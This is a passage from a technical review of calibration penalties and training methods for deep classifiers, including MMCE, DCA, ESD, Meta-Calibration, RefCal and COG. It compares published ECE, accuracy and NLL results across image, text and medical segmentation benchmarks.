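Marx, Zalouk and Ermon (2023), in *Calibration by Distribution Matching*, treat calibration as a comparison of two sets of pairs. One set pairs each predicted vector with the true label. The other pairs it with a label drawn at random from the predicted probabilities themselves. If the classifier is fully calibrated, the two sets have the same distribution, and the penalty is a kernel-based distance between them. If the kernel for labels only checks whether two labels are the same, the squared distance works out to

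(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(fᵢ, fⱼ) · (yᵢ − fᵢ)ᵀ(yⱼ − fⱼ)

This is MMCE with a vector of residuals instead of a single residual, and no kernel in the denominator. The user has to choose the kernel and its width. The same idea applies to forecasts of continuous quantities.

### Fixed correctness and cancelling errors

Any measure of calibration must let some residuals cancel. Among predictions with a confidence of 0.8, the right answers have residuals of 0.2 and the wrong ones −0.8, and these should average to zero if 80% are right. But a measure understates the calibration error if it also lets an overconfident group cancel an underconfident group at a different confidence.

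| Penalty | Is correctness held fixed? | Where can opposite errors cancel? | Settings besides λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCA | Yes | Across the whole batch | None |
| MDCA | Not used, only labels | Across the whole batch, within each class | None |
| MMCE | Yes | Mostly at similar confidence | Kernel width |
| SB-ECE | Yes | Within overlapping bins | Number of bins, T |
| AvUC | Yes | Nowhere, as it adds no residuals | Entropy threshold |
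| ESD | Yes | In the running totals | None |
| Kernel density | Not used, only labels | Among similar probability vectors | Bandwidth, exponent |
| Distribution matching | Not used, only labels | Mostly among similar probability vectors | Kernel and its width |

DCA, MMCE and ESD hold correctness fixed during differentiation. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, cᵢ is always 1, and training can lower these penalties on those examples only by raising confidence.

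### Results from the original papers, 2018 to 2023

The original tests of MMCE, SB-ECE, MDCA and ESD are now dated. They used ResNets, BERT-type encoders and older designs, nearly all of which were overconfident when trained with cross-entropy. The table compares cross-entropy alone with cross-entropy plus the penalty. SNLI and ANLI contain sentence pairs like those in Dogah's tests, and people wrote the ANLI pairs to fool language models.

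| Penalty | Data | Network | Runs | ECE without | ECE with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCE | CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 50 layers | Not given | 4.3% | 1.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| MMCE | CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 32 layers | Not given | 19.6% | 6.9% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| MMCE | CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | Not given | 15.0% | 8.9% | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| MMCE | 20 Newsgroups | Convolutional text network | Not given | 16.5% | 6.5% | 74.2% | 73.9% |
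| SB-ECE | ImageNet | ResNet, 50 layers | 10 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 75.8% | 74.7% |
| MDCA | CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 32 layers | Not given | 4.3% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| MDCA | House numbers | ResNet, 20 layers | Not given | 1.6% | 0.4% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| ESD | CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 50 layers | 5 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| ESD | CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 34 layers | 5 | 23.8% | 13.6% | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| ESD | ImageNet, 100 classes | ResNet, 18 layers | 5 | 10.3% | 1.8% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
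| ESD | SNLI | BERT | 5 | 4.2% | 1.0% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| ESD | ANLI | RoBERTa | 5 | 35.9% | 28.8% | 49.4% | 48.0% |

The ECE figures for different penalties are not directly comparable because papers compute ECE differently. Karandikar and colleagues, for example, used bins with equal numbers of images and a root-mean-square version of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

MMCE has the most favourable results. ECE fell in all 11 settings tested, and accuracy rose in eight. A 110-layer ResNet trained with MMCE on CIFAR-10 also kept many of its confident predictions. It gave 72% of test images a confidence above 0.99, and 99.7% of those predictions were right. With cross-entropy and temperature scaling, the share was 40%, with 99.6% right. But the comparison with temperature scaling on 20 Newsgroups is doubtful, because scaling lowered the ECE of cross-entropy only from 16.5% to 15.8%,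 while Mukhoti and colleagues later used it to reach 2.4% on the same data.

MDCA helped less on harder tasks when added to cross-entropy. ECE fell from 9.3% to 9.0% for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and from 14.9% to 14.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, but it rose from 14.8% to 16.5% on 20 Newsgroups. MDCA worked better with focal loss, lowering ECE from 2.3% to 0.7% for the same ResNet on CIFAR-100, though most of the improvement over cross-entropy in that case came from focal loss itself.

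SB-ECE also did better with focal loss than with cross-entropy. For a wide ResNet trained with focal loss on CIFAR-100, it lowered ECE from 4.7% to 2.3%, and accuracy went from 78.3% to 78.6%, averaged over ten runs. Focal loss had left this network underconfident, so the penalty must have raised its confidence, which a loss that only restrains confidence could not have done. With cross-entropy on ImageNet, SB-ECE lowered ECE by 0.7 points and accuracy by 1.1 points. Soft AvUC did better there, with an ECE of 2.3% and an accuracy of 75.6%, but temperature scaling brought the ECE of plain cross-entropy down to 2.2% without changing accuracy.

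ESD lowered accuracy in all six settings that Yoon and colleagues tested, by 0.2 points on MNIST to 1.4 points on ANLI. Part of this loss comes from how they chose λ. They took the value with the lowest validation ECE among those that lost less than 1.5% accuracy, which accepts a small loss of accuracy for any gain in calibration. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues instead kept the most accurate network, which favours weak penalties. The accuracy figures in the table therefore depend on these rules as well as on the penalties. Yoon and colleagues also reserved a tenth of the training set for the penalty, which left fewer examples for cross-entropy.

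## Why can a penalty succeed on training data and fail on test data?

A calibration penalty usually compares confidence with accuracy on the training data, but its purpose is to reduce overconfidence on new data. Deep networks often end up classifying nearly all their training examples correctly. Once they do, the penalty pushes confidence up to match that accuracy.

### When training accuracy reaches 100%

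DCA is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in a batch. If every answer in the batch is right, accuracy is 1 and

DCA = 1 − average confidence

When the classifier gets every training example right, the penalty is zero only if every confidence is 1, which is also where cross-entropy is lowest. The penalty can even push confidence up harder than cross-entropy does. If training averages both over the batch, then for a right answer with confidence p, cross-entropy has a slope of −1/p and the penalty, weighted by λ, has a slope of −λ. At λ = 10 and p = 0.95, the penalty pushes 9.5 times as hard. Liang and colleagues used weights of this size successfully, perhaps because they trained only a small classifier on fixed features, which makes memorising harder.

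MMCE has the same problem. When every answer is right, each residual is 1 − pᵢ, and

MMCE² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) · k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

No term is negative, so the terms can't cancel, and MMCE is zero only when every confidence is 1. If a correct answer's confidence is below 0.6, the kernel can sometimes lower it slightly, away from the confidences of more confident answers, but this doesn't move the minimum.

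The weighted MMCE of Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues avoids this problem only when a batch contains mistakes. If just one answer in a batch of 128 is wrong and the network is equally confident in all of them, the penalty still pulls that confidence towards 0.5. If no answers are wrong, the penalty is the same as the unweighted version and is lowest when confidence is 1.

*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) argues that penalties based on training error have no effect once a network puts all its probability on the right training labels. Before the network reaches that point, DCA and MMCE add to the pressure towards full confidence.

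### While training errors remain

Earlier in training, a penalty can lower confidence, but only to the level of the training accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 90% of its training images and 75% of its test images correctly. The DCA penalty is zero when average confidence on the training images is 90%. If the network is equally confident on test images, it is still overconfident by 15 percentage points.

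Carrell and colleagues found that networks trained with cross-entropy alone are usually calibrated on their training data, so the penalty may also have little to correct there.

If this argument is right, penalties should help more on tasks where networks keep making training mistakes for longer. In *Meta-Calibration*, Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021) trained four image networks with weighted MMCE on the training data. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose slightly for all four, from 4.2% to 4.5% for a 50-layer ResNet. On the harder CIFAR-100, it fell for all four, from 12.6% to 9.0% for the same ResNet. Mukhoti and colleagues had found only a small gain on CIFAR-100. In *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, Huang, Park and Simeone (2024) used weighted MMCE with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and lowered ECE by a little over a fifth.

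This explanation doesn't account so well for the original MMCE result on CIFAR-10, where ECE fell by more than two thirds. Without the penalty, the ResNet in that experiment was two percentage points less accurate than the one in the later test, so it may have fitted its training data less closely.

### Splitting the training data

One remedy is to compute the penalty on held-out examples that cross-entropy doesn't use. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.99 on every image and correctly classifies all the images used for cross-entropy but only 75% of the held-out images. DCA is 0.01 on the cross-entropy images, where it pushes confidence up, and 0.24 on the held-out images, where it pushes confidence down.

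Karandikar and colleagues call their version interleaved training. In each epoch, they train first with cross-entropy on the larger part of the data, then with the penalty on the held-out part. They used it where cross-entropy had led to memorisation. Their wide ResNet had an ECE of 0.05% on training data and 2.7% on test data for CIFAR-10, and 0.45% and 6.9% for CIFAR-100. Their ImageNet network had a higher ECE on training data (4.3%) than on test data (3.4%), so they applied the penalty to the ordinary training data instead.

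Splitting the data didn't always help. With SB-ECE as the penalty, the root-mean-square version of test ECE fell from 9.1% to 6.9% on CIFAR-100 but rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10.

Yoon and colleagues held out a tenth of the training set and minimised

cross-entropy on the other nine tenths + λ × penalty on the held-out tenth

They trained MMCE, SB-ECE and ESD this way, leaving out MMCE's weights because the split already deals with the shortage of misclassified examples. All three penalties lowered test ECE on all six image and text datasets. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, ECE was 3.8% with MMCE, 4.3% with SB-ECE and 1.8% with ESD. On CIFAR-100, however, ECE remained between 13.6% and 14.7% with all three. Because all three penalties used the split, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from it.

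### Meta-Calibration

Bohdal and colleagues went further with Meta-Calibration, which trains the network's weights with cross-entropy and uses calibration on held-out data only to set the amount of label smoothing. The method uses either one smoothing value for all classes or one for each class. On CIFAR-100 that means at most 100 values, which leaves far less room to memorise the held-out labels than a network's millions of weights would.

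To adjust these values by gradient descent, they needed a version of ECE that changes smoothly. Their differentiable ECE, or DECE, uses soft bins, much like SB-ECE, and also replaces the right-or-wrong value. The rank of the true class is 1 plus the number of classes with a higher logit. DECE replaces each yes-or-no comparison in this count with a steep sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, which gives a soft rank R, and then sets

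soft correctness = max(0, 2 − R)

Soft correctness is about 1 when the true class is clearly ahead (R is about 1) and about 0 when another class is clearly ahead (R is at least about 2). Only near-ties fall in between, so soft correctness has a useful gradient for those examples and almost none for the rest.

Training alternates between the network and the smoothing values:

1. The program draws one batch from the training data and one from a separate held-out set.
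2. It softens the training labels with the current smoothing values, which start at zero.
3. It updates the network with one cross-entropy step on the softened labels.
4. It computes DECE on the held-out batch, with unsoftened labels.
5. It works out how slightly different smoothing values in step 2 would have changed this DECE, and adjusts them to lower it.

Step 5 requires differentiating through the network's update. To save computation, Bohdal and colleagues simulate that update for only the final layer, while the real update changes the whole network.

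The table shows results averaged over three runs, with a separate smoothing value for each class. The fixed version of label smoothing uses 0.05 throughout.

| Data | Network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, fixed smoothing | ECE, Meta-Calibration | Error, cross-entropy | Error, fixed smoothing | Error, Meta-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 50 layers | 4.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
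| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 50 layers | 12.6% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 22.4% | 21.9% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 17.2% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 22.0% | 22.1% | 24.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Convolutional text network | 17.0% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 26.7% | 26.2% | 26.7% |
| SST | Tree-LSTM | 5.2% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 11.6% | 12.1% | 12.9% |

Meta-Calibration had a lower ECE than fixed smoothing in nine of the ten settings, but a higher error than cross-entropy in nine. Some of the extra error arose because Meta-Calibration trained on 80% of the original training set and the other methods on 90%. When Bohdal and colleagues retrained an 18-layer ResNet on the full 90% with the final smoothing values, its CIFAR-10 error fell from 5.2% to 4.8%, slightly below that of cross-entropy, and its ECE fell from 1.4% to 1.1%. On CIFAR-100, retraining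 lowered the error from 24.0% to 23.1% but raised ECE from 3.4% to 6.4%. The best amount of smoothing on CIFAR-100 seems to change during training, so the final values don't suit a whole run.

They also tested which part of the method matters, again with the 18-layer ResNet:

| Loss on training data | Measure used to tune smoothing | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 error |
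|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 4.2% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 22.9% |
| Cross-entropy + DECE | None | 3.8% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 29.5% |
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 1.5% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 24.3% |
| Cross-entropy | MMCE | 37.7% | 5.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% |
| Cross-entropy | DECE | 1.4% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 24.0% |

Adding DECE to the training loss doubled the error on CIFAR-10 and hardly improved ECE. Tuning the smoothing on held-out data with ordinary cross-entropy worked almost as well as tuning it with DECE, so most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from the held-out data and the smoothing rather than from DECE. However, tuning with MMCE gave an ECE of 37.7%, so a poor choice of measure can still ruin the result.

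Training with Meta-Calibration took 2.4 to 3.6 times as long as training with cross-entropy. For the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, training time rose from 8.9 hours to 24.3. Cross-entropy networks with temperature scaling alone had a lower ECE than Meta-Calibration networks in six of the ten settings.

The method is more useful when the test data differ from the training data. Bohdal and colleagues corrupted the held-out images, for example by changing their brightness, and tested the 18-layer ResNet on other corruptions. Average ECE was 9.4%, compared with 13.8% when the held-out images were clean.

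### Small batches give noisy estimates

Even on held-out data, each image gives only one right-or-wrong value, so an estimate of calibration error from a small batch is rough and can have the wrong sign.

Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.90 on every image and a true accuracy of 0.87. With batches of 128 images, the network will get more than 90% of the answers right by chance in about one batch in seven, and DCA will then push confidence up even though the network is overconfident. With batches of 512, this happens in about one batch in forty. Real confidences vary, so a penalty that compares predictions of similar confidence has even fewer images for each comparison.

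Larger batches need more memory, and splitting the data leaves fewer examples to fill them. In the CIFAR experiments by Yoon and colleagues, the held-out tenth contained 4,500 images, fewer than nine batches of 512. ESD corrects for chance so that its estimate is right on average, but the estimate still varies from batch to batch.

NeSCal, the loss from *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, penalises differences between the predictions for images that the network represents similarly, without estimating accuracy. Suppose two such images each have a true chance of 0.8 of being classified correctly, and the confidences are 0.95 and 0.85. Averaging them to 0.90 lowers the total squared error from 0.025 to 0.020, but both confidences are still 0.10 too high. Smoothing can remove only the part of the error that differs between neighbours, and neighbours are often overconfident together.

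### Image segmentation

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel of an image, or to every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a medical scan. A scan can contain more than 100 million voxels, which is enough to estimate calibration error from a single scan. But these voxels are less informative than the same number of separate images, because a network tends to make the same mistakes on neighbouring voxels.

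*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* tests a penalty based on this idea, with only two scans per batch. For each class, the penalty sorts the voxels into 20 bins by predicted probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of voxels that belong to the class. The average calibration error (ACE) is the mean of these gaps, weighting every bin equally. In ECE, the huge number of easy background voxels would outweigh the uncertain ones near the edge of an organ or tumour. The paper compares ordinary hard bins with soft bins similar to those in SB-ECE.

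The Dice score measures segmentation quality. It is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect score is 1. The baseline network was trained on a Dice loss plus cross-entropy.

| Scans | ACE, baseline | ACE, temperature scaling | ACE, hard bins | ACE, soft bins | Dice, baseline | Dice, hard bins | Dice, soft bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
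| Heart | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.864 |
| Abdominal organs | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.883 | 0.881 | 0.879 |
| Brain tumours | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.102 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| Kidneys and kidney tumours | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.860 |

On average, hard bins lowered ACE by 16% and left the Dice score almost unchanged, which is about as good as temperature scaling. Soft bins lowered ACE by 33% but also lowered the Dice score by 0.7 points out of 100, and the drop was statistically significant on every dataset except the kidney dataset.

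The penalty used the same scans as the rest of the training loss, so it would again fail to restrain the confidence of a network that labelled every training voxel correctly. The gains on test scans suggest that these networks still had calibration errors on their training scans for the penalty to correct. The results look best on ACE, which the penalty minimises. Neither version significantly improved ECE on the abdominal or kidney scans.

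The drop in segmentation quality also depended on the penalty weight, λ. On the heart scans, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 steadily lowered ACE with both hard and soft bins. The Dice score dropped noticeably only at the highest weight with hard bins, but fell more sharply with soft bins, especially from λ = 1 upwards.

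## Must better calibration cost accuracy?

In principle, better calibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy. A classifier that gives the true class probabilities for every input is perfectly calibrated, and choosing the most likely class gives the highest accuracy any classifier can reach. These probabilities also minimize any proper loss. They still minimize the total loss after a calibration penalty is added, whatever its weight λ, as long as the penalty is zero for calibrated predictions.

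Calibrating an imperfect classifier doesn't have to reduce its accuracy. Suppose we replace each vector of probabilities it outputs with the true class frequencies among the inputs that receive that vector. The new predictions are perfectly calibrated, and they pick the most common class in each group, so accuracy stays the same or rises.

Replacing each prediction with the true class frequencies among the inputs that receive it would remove calibration error, although nobody knows these frequencies exactly. No such correction can restore lost refinement. Popordanoska and colleagues proved that information can only stay the same or shrink as it passes from a network's inputs through its layers to its predictions. Once a network represents two kinds of image identically, no later layer or correction can distinguish them. A calibration loss therefore does lasting harm if it lowers calibration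 error by discarding information.

### Low calibration error without accuracy

If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 10% has a confidence of 10% and an accuracy of 10%, so its ECE is 0 even though it ignores its input.

A less extreme case has two classes. Classifier A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.99. Classifier B is right 90% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.90.

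| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.240 |
| B | 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.325 |
| A after temperature scaling (T = 1.56) | 95% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.199 |

B has the lower ECE, but A has the lower NLL even before scaling. If ECE is added as a penalty with weight λ, the total loss is 0.240 + 0.04λ for A and 0.325 for B, so B has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 2.1. The scaled version of A has a lower total loss than either, 0.199 at every λ. In this example, the penalty lowers accuracy only if training fails to find the scaled version of A.

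### Why training can miss the best solution

A simple model may be unable to get both accuracy and calibration right with the same settings. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) studies logistic regression with weight decay. The amount of weight decay that gives the lowest error differs from the amount that gives the lowest loss, and the model is better calibrated at the lowest loss. This conflict disappears if confidence can be adjusted separately from weight decay. According to *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023), combining weight decay with temperature scaling can give both good accuracy and good calibration.

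Too much weight decay produces the uninformative classifier again. In experiments with one input feature, *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) finds that calibration error is lowest at an intermediate amount of weight decay. With an extremely large amount, the model gives every input the same probability, the overall frequency of the class.

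Finite data makes the best solution harder to find, because the penalty is computed from noisy estimates. Improper losses add another difficulty. A network that minimizes focal loss still ranks the most likely class first, but one with limited capacity may not reach the minimum for every input.

The two parts of the training loss can also pull the weights in opposite directions. Let g be the gradient of the classification loss and h the gradient of the penalty. A small training step of size η changes the classification loss by about

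−η · (‖g‖² + λ · g·h)

The gradient of the classification loss, g, and the gradient of the calibration penalty, h, conflict when g·h is negative. A small gradient step then raises the classification loss if the penalty's coefficient λ is greater than ‖g‖² / |g·h|. Such conflicts are common in an overconfident batch, where cross-entropy raises the confidence of right answers and a penalty such as DCA lowers it. Because all predictions share the same network weights, the update can reduce accuracy on other examples.

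*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves a related result for language models trained with rewards for right answers. If a model is overconfident overall but more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, rewarding right answers also raises its already excessive confidence, so the update that improves accuracy makes calibration worse. The proof covers only a single small training step, so it doesn't show that a fully trained model must trade accuracy against calibration.

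Some methods remove the conflict from each update instead of relying on λ. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) trains image classifiers to cope with unfamiliar data and alters any update that would raise calibration error on familiar data. A weighted sum of the two losses could also work after careful tuning, but its results varied more between datasets. PCGrad, an older method that treats both gradients equally, was more accurate on tissue slides and wildlife photographs, but the new method had a lower ECE on both. There was therefore still a choice between accuracy and calibration, even with conflicts removed from each update.

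### Tracing a frontier with λ

To see how a penalty affects accuracy, one can train a network at each of several values of its weight λ and plot accuracy against ECE. A network is on the frontier if no other network is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Moving along the frontier improves one measure and worsens the other. Any network off the frontier is a worse choice than some network on it.

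*Boundary-weighted logit consistency improves calibration of segmentation networks* (2023) includes such a sweep on medical scans, with few training examples. The penalty discourages a network from giving different logits to altered versions of the same scan. The Dice score, here out of 100, replaces accuracy.

| λ | Dice, prostate scans | ECE, prostate scans | Dice, heart scans | ECE, heart scans |
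|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 24% | 76 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 66 | 25% | 75 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 66 | 24% | 75 | 17% |
| 1 | 65 | 18% | 75 | 13% |
| 10 | 63 | 13% | 70 | 16% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered ECE by 6 or 7 points and the Dice score by only 1. On the prostate scans, raising λ to 10 lowered ECE by another 5 points and Dice by 2, so λ = 10 is still on the frontier. On the heart scans, λ = 10 is off the frontier because λ = 1 gave both a higher Dice score and a lower ECE. The results varied by 11 to 14 points around each average, so the smallest differences mean little.

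Accepting worse calibration does not always improve classification. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) tests a penalty that favours correct decisions, so a larger λ might be expected to improve classification at the expense of calibration. On one dataset with 47 classes, raising λ past a critical value did not improve macro-F1, a classification score that weights every class equally. At higher values, ECE and NLL rose and macro-F1 fell slightly. The result may not hold for other datasets.

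Choosing λ by ECE alone favours the end of the frontier where predictions are least informative. Choosing the epoch by ECE has the same problem. *Socrates Loss* (2026) tests a loss meant to improve classification and calibration together. In one setting, ECE was 2.4% at epoch 25, when accuracy was only 35%, and between 3.3% and 4.8% at seven later checkpoints up to epoch 300. Choosing among these checkpoints by ECE would have selected the network from epoch 25.

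A proper loss is a safer guide because it also penalizes lost refinement. Another option is to look for methods that no other method beats on both accuracy and calibration. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* uses this test, and its NeSCal loss passed in five of eight image and tabular settings, both before and after temperature scaling. The comparison after scaling matters because temperature scaling can usually lower the ECE of a network trained at λ = 0 without reducing its accuracy, so a calibration loss is useful only if it improves on that scaled network.

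### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

Researchers often use the network saved at the epoch with the lowest validation loss. This loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and Berta and colleagues found that the two are lowest at different epochs.

They estimated calibration error and refinement separately by fitting a temperature on the validation set after every epoch. The amount by which temperature scaling lowers the loss estimates calibration error, and the loss that remains estimates refinement. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, calibration error reached its minimum early, while refinement kept improving after the total loss had started to rise. The epoch with the lowest total loss therefore had more calibration error than an earlier epoch and worse refinement than a later one. They trained this network without weight decay to make the effect larger.

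Since temperature scaling can lower calibration error later, they propose ignoring it when choosing the epoch:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. After each epoch, fit a temperature and record the validation loss after scaling.
3. Keep the epoch where this scaled loss is lowest, together with its temperature.

The table compares the results of this rule with those of the usual one, averaged over ten runs. Both versions use temperature scaling at the end, so only the choice of epoch differs.

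| Data | Network | Accuracy, usual rule | Accuracy, new rule | NLL, usual rule | NLL, new rule | ECE, usual rule | ECE, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 18 layers | 94.6% | 95.1% | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 96.3% | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 18 layers | 73.2% | 73.0% | 1.015 | 0.983 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 78.4% | 78.5% | 0.798 | 0.771 | 2.0% | 1.6% |

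On CIFAR-10, the new rule raised accuracy by about half a point. On CIFAR-100, it lowered NLL by about 3%, and accuracy changed by no more than the variation between runs. On house numbers, the two rules gave nearly identical results. Choosing the epoch by validation accuracy gave about the same accuracy, but NLL was slightly higher in all six settings.

They also tested the rule on 196 tabular datasets, with XGBoost and two kinds of neural network. It helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 rows and often improved accuracy as well as NLL. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, partly because a small validation set gives a poor estimate of the scaled loss.

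A linear classifier on two balanced classes with Gaussian data shows why the minima can differ. Write a for how well the weight vector lines up with the true one, which Berta and colleagues call the expertise level, and s for the size of the weight vector, the confidence level. Then

error rate = Φ(−a/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Refinement also depends only on a. Calibration error depends on s as well, and is zero when s = a. With a = 3.29, the error rate is 5%. If s = 5, the classifier is overconfident, and a temperature of 5 / 3.29 = 1.52 fixes this. Nothing in training forces s to equal a at the moment when a is highest.

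For logistic regression with weight decay, the calibration and refinement parts of the loss can be calculated exactly in the limit of many features and examples. The amount of weight decay that was best for calibration differed from the amount that was best for refinement. In one example, with two training examples per feature and a lowest possible error of 10%, choosing the weight decay by refinement and then rescaling reduced the loss by 2%. For other data, the reduction reached 25%.

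Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first during training also depends on the data. Calibration error usually does if most features are about equally informative, as in the image experiments. If a few informative features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first. Training past that point can still lower calibration error, but it makes refinement error worse.

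### RefCal: a separate training stage for refinement

Berta and colleagues change only which network they keep. RefCal, which Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) present in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, also changes how the network is trained. Earlier work had treated calibration and refinement as competing because they add up to the Brier score. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues object that the two compete only if that total stays constant, and a better network can lower both.

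They want images of the same class to have similar internal features. If zᵢ is the feature vector of image i, scaled to length 1, their surrogate loss is

Σᵢ (½ · minₚ ‖zᵢ − zₚ‖² − ½ · minₙ ‖zᵢ − zₙ‖²)

where p runs over the other images of the same class and n over images of other classes. The loss is low when the nearest image of the same class is close and the nearest image of another class is far away. This is a property of the features, so it is related to the refinement part of a proper loss but not equal to it.

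The network trains for 1,000 epochs on the supervised contrastive loss instead of on this surrogate formula. That existing loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes apart. The paper proves that it is always higher than the surrogate, so lowering it also lowers an upper bound on the surrogate. The features are then frozen, and a linear classifier is trained on top of them for 100 epochs with cross-entropy or a calibration loss.

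The table shows results for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and on a version of it with unequal class sizes. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Loss or correction | CIFAR-100 accuracy, ordinary → RefCal | CIFAR-100 ECE, ordinary → RefCal | Unequal classes: accuracy, ordinary → RefCal | Unequal classes: ECE, ordinary → RefCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.9% → 76.1% | 6.0% → 5.2% | 47.6% → 58.5% | 21.7% → 13.8% |
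| Cross-entropy, then temperature scaling | 73.9% → 76.1% | 8.0% → 6.6% | 45.4% → 58.5% | 28.3% → 7.6% |
| Label smoothing | 74.7% → 75.8% | 11.0% → 9.2% | 47.8% → 58.9% | 9.2% → 8.8% |
| MMCE | 72.7% → 75.0% | 8.7% → 8.4% | 49.1% → 55.9% | 25.9% → 7.9% |
| Focal loss with MDCA | 73.5% → 75.9% | 5.7% → 5.3% | 46.2% → 58.7% | 11.3% → 10.8% |
| MbLS | 75.9% → 75.9% | 4.8% → 8.5% | 48.1% → 58.8% | 8.4% → 8.6% |
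| MixUp | 78.3% → 74.8% | 5.5% → 27.0% | 52.9% → 56.4% | 6.1% → 18.8% |

In most rows, accuracy and ECE improved together, so the two don't have to conflict. The exceptions are MbLS, where ECE rose on both datasets, and MixUp, where ECE rose sharply on both and accuracy also fell on the balanced dataset. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues suspect that some calibration methods suit the contrastive features better than others.

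The calibration losses contributed little to the improvement in calibration on the balanced data. Among the RefCal networks, the one trained with plain cross-entropy had the lowest ECE, so the improvement came from the features. On the imbalanced data, temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE without reducing accuracy, while MMCE had almost the same ECE but was 2.6 points less accurate.

Some of the baselines look doubtful. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of ordinary cross-entropy on both datasets. With unequal classes, it also appears to have lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, although temperature scaling can't lower the accuracy of a given network. The accuracy gain was much smaller on ImageNet-LT, where an 18-layer ResNet went from 41.8% to 42.2%, although ECE fell from 16.1% to 10.8%.

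### Calibration in One Go: a slower last layer

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, keep ordinary cross-entropy and add no penalty. Their method, COG, treats training as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader is a calibrator, which can be the network's own last layer, and the follower is the rest of the network. Both parts learn from the same batches, but the last layer takes much smaller steps:

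last layer ← last layer − η₁ · gradient

other layers ← other layers − η₂ · gradient, with η₁ < η₂

On CIFAR-100, η₁ was 0.00001 and η₂ was 0.001. The method adds only one setting, the learning rate of the last layer, and needs no separate calibration data.

The game doesn't explain why this should improve calibration. Both players minimise the same cross-entropy on the same data, so the game has the same optimum as ordinary training. Any benefit must come from the path that training takes. For example, a slow last layer may keep the logits from growing as fast.

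The main tests used a 101-layer ResNet, trained from scratch five times on each dataset. The ECE figures use 10 bins.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, COG | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, COG | NLL, ordinary training | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, COG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.8% | 95.8% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 89.9% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
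| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 70.5% | 26.6% | 8.0% | 2.98 | 1.78 | 1.08 |

COG lowered ECE on all three datasets. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, fell by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on house numbers. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling after ordinary training did better than COG on every measure, with an accuracy of 90.7%, an ECE of 0.7% and an NLL of 0.28. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling failed to converge, and accuracy dropped to 46.4%.

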